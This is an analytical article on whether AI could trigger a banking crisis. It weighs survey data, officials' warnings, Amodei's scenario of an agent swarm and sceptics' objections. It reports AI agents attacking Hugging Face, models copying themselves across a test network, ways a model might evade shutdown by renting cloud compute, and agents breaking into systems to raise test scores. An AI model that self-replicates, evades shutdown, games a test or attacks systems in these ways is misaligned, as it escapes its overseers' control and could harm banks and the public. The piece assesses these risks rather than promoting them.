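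The groups are small, with 20 people in spring 2026 and 23 in autumn. The percentages Mint reports correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Risk named | Spring 2026 (of 20) | Autumn 2026 (of 23) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI | 10 | 20 |
| A fall in the prices of risky assets | 7 | 12 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 10 |

Each respondent accounts for more than four percentage points in the autumn figures. Even so, the rise in the share naming AI is probably too large to be due to chance differences in who answered, especially as only 7 of 23 named it in November 2025.

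"Salient" means a contact thought the risk worth mentioning. The survey counts someone who puts the chance of an AI-related crisis at 2% the same as someone who puts it at 50%, so if all 23 people had put it at 2% and said they were worried, the result would have been 100%. Policy uncertainty was the top concern in November 2025, and no banking crisis followed in the next year.

The AI category also mixes different fears. The 87% would include both a contact who expects AI companies' profits to disappoint and one who fears an attack on the payment system. A year earlier, the concern was mainly that a change of mood about AI could bring down share prices, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025) reported. The jump in mentions of cyberattacks suggests that fear of attacks explains part of the increase since then, but the published figures don't show how many contacts had a rogue AI in mind.

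The number of contacts who named a risk also doesn't measure how severe it would be. More contacts named a fall in asset prices than cyberattacks, but the Federal Reserve's report put cyberattacks and public debt among the risks with potentially the worst consequences, according to Habertürk. An earlier edition of the report's chapter on near-term risks warned that a cyberattack could lead to depositor runs and fire sales.

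The contacts answered in September and October, soon after OpenAI had published its account of the attack on Hugging Face and while the South Korean thefts were in the news. People tend to name what they have just read about. The survey was too early to reflect the turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned in November, so worries about AI shares may have grown since. The contacts know markets and funding well, but that gives them no special knowledge of whether an AI agent could get into a bank's core systems.

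### What officials warned about

Three days after the survey came out, Barr (2026) gave *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. He warned of cyberattacks by criminals using AI and by rogue agents. He also feared herding and, according to CNA, market manipulation by self-learning algorithms. On asset prices, he was concerned about forced selling if AI investment reversed. Only the warning about rogue agents depends on an AI system acting outside its instructions.

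In his 31 August letter for the Financial Stability Board, Andrew Bailey also treated cyber risk separately from asset prices. He listed "stretched asset valuations" in AI among several weaknesses that left markets exposed to a correction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026).

The most alarming official statement came from Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF. In June she said that AI of the same class as Anthropic's Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web (2026). Taken literally, this is a warning about possible misuse by people, with no estimate of how likely it is. The IMF's Tobias Adrian was more measured at a conference later that month. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) left open whether the high valuations of AI companies were a risk to the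 whole system. He separately discussed AI's effect on the work of banks and markets, a subject that would include herding.

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, argued in Venice that the financial instability AI could set off was a greater danger than the technology itself. She wanted international coordination that no existing institution provides.

These officials have better information than almost anyone else about how banks would cope, including the unpublished results of drills. They also have reasons to choose their words for effect. A warning can persuade banks to spend more on defences, as the European Central Bank's announcement of its cyber test apparently did. But a central banker who announced a 10% chance that large banks would stop paying next year might cause a run on those banks.

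Official reassurances are weak evidence too. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that banks had long been leaders in cybersecurity and that consumers should not worry about their safety as AI advanced, ABA Banking Journal reported. He may well be right, but a treasury secretary would probably say this even if he were worried.

### Amodei's swarm and the AI insiders

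People at AI companies have been more specific about timing. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". The swarm would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to remove, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the possible damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

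Amodei accepts that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. He argues that those agents lacked the ability, but not the willingness, to do more harm, so a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do far more. His warning applies only if agents become much more capable while their developers fail to make them better behaved or better contained. He gives no probability that such a swarm will appear.

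His position helps him judge how fast AI systems are improving, but it also gives him conflicting interests. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, whose failure is his main example, and stands to gain a reputation for caution. But he is asking for limits on his own industry and acknowledges that similar incidents happened at Anthropic. He writes that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit.

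*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that many AI industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. Officials at the companies thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many leading researchers and executives considered a major incident inevitable. OpenAI said its teams worked through a range of scenarios but did not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

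This is the closest thing to a dated forecast, and by October 2027 we should know whether it was right. But nobody defined a "major event", which might include an outage that closed one bank's website for a morning or an attack on a power grid that left every bank working normally. The insiders are unnamed, and "many" could mean ten people or a hundred. Their companies were also planning how to influence the laws that politicians would write after a disaster, which gives them a reason to talk about one in advance. Most importantly, they cannot tell from their expertise in AI whether depositors would panic or how much a central bank would lend.

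### What the sceptics dispute

Greg Notch of Expel and others find the swarm far-fetched, and some critics think people have misunderstood the Hugging Face attack. In Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that the company's containment was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack negligence.

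If they are right, ordinary care would prevent many such attacks, which lowers the risk at careful companies but does less to protect a bank from careless ones. Agents that broke into a bank to get a better test score could do as much damage as agents with aims of their own.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubts that a swarm could survive outside its developer's control. The most capable models can run only in a very small number of huge data centres, so the developer or the data centre's owner could switch them off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technology, thinks a model might get round this by arranging to run on the computers of a cloud company, which might not realise that its customer was an AI.

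In October, Anthropic published experiments relevant to this dispute. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model) could already do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves to other machines. They spread across a simplified test network but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic thought such models might manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

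Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than [a] hint of vendor exaggeration" in this, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). The experiments weaken Thickstun's objection but do not remove it. A model small enough to run on hijacked household devices can spread more easily than a large one, but it is probably worse at breaking into a bank. Anthropic suggested that small models might then spread to the powerful processors in data centres, but each added step makes the scenario less certain.

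Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, raises a different objection. In his blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he points out that self-spreading attacks are decades old and argues that familiar defences can stop even the fastest. This is a useful correction to companies that sell AI defences by claiming nothing else will work. It is less convincing for an attacker that changes its method when a defence blocks it. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worries about a worm that can improvise in this way.

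Past failures support the sceptics to some extent. WannaCry infected millions of systems by Hutchins's count. In 2024 a security company's faulty update grounded flights and knocked out some financial firms around the world. Neither caused a banking crisis, but no opponent was trying to stop the repairs in either case.

Most economists who expect the financial system to hold accept that an attack could succeed, but doubt that it would bring down the system. They can point to Danielsson's view that an attack becomes systemic only when the system is already under stress, and to Duffie and Younger's calculations about runs on large banks. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also judged the banking system sound, with historically high capital ratios, although banks still had sizeable hidden losses from higher interest rates. None of these judgements covers an attack that destroys both the records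 and the back-ups of several large banks.

The two kinds of doubt compound. Suppose a security specialist thinks there is a 10% chance that a swarm will stop payments at several banks, and an economist thinks such a stoppage has a 10% chance of becoming a banking crisis. Both might reasonably call the danger serious, but together their estimates imply a 1% chance of a banking crisis that starts this way.

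### How large the damage would be

"Hundreds of billions of dollars" could mean about $200 billion to $900 billion. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. American banks had about $2 trillion of capital in early 2023. They probably have more now, which would make the figures in the last two columns of the table somewhat smaller.

| Damage | Share of a year's US output | Share of bank capital if banks bore all of it | Share of bank capital if banks bore a tenth |
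|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $200 billion | 0.7% | 10% | 1% |
| $500 billion | 1.7% | 25% | 2.5% |
| $900 billion | 3% | 45% | 4.5% |

The last column is probably closer to what would happen if a botnet disrupted the internet. Shops, airlines and factories would lose business first, and banks would lose money mainly when those firms failed to repay their loans. Amodei's figure is also not limited to the United States, so other countries would bear part of the damage.

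Banks have coped with larger paper losses, such as the $2 trillion that rising interest rates had caused by March 2023. But most could wait for their bonds and loans to mature, whereas they might never recover money lost in an attack.

It also matters which banks take the loss. If a loss of $200 billion fell evenly on all banks, the example bank's equity would drop from 8 to 7.2. If the same loss fell only on banks with a tenth of the industry's capital, it would wipe out all of their capital.

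Past large banking crises cost an average of about 20% of GDP over four years. A crisis of that size would cost the United States around $6 trillion in lost output, twelve times Amodei's figure of $500 billion. Damage of $500 billion would be an economic disaster, but it would lead to a banking crisis only if runs, fire sales or a long stoppage of payments multiplied the original loss.

### Whether anyone has given a probability

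As far as their published accounts show, none of these surveys and warnings gives a probability for a banking crisis caused by AI. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, comes closest. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), she says the likelihood of AI models spreading by themselves is unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". That spread would have to happen well before any bank stopped paying.

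A forecaster would first have to define an AI-caused crisis. A collapse in AI shares that ruined several banks might qualify even if every model had followed its instructions. Investigators would also have to show that an AI system was responsible.

The past rate of one systemic crisis in 43 years, or about 2.3% a year from all causes, is a rough starting point. A forecaster who believed AI had raised the risk to 3.3%, an increase of more than two-fifths, would have good reason to name AI in every survey. That forecaster would still put the chance of an AI-caused crisis in any one year at only about 1%.
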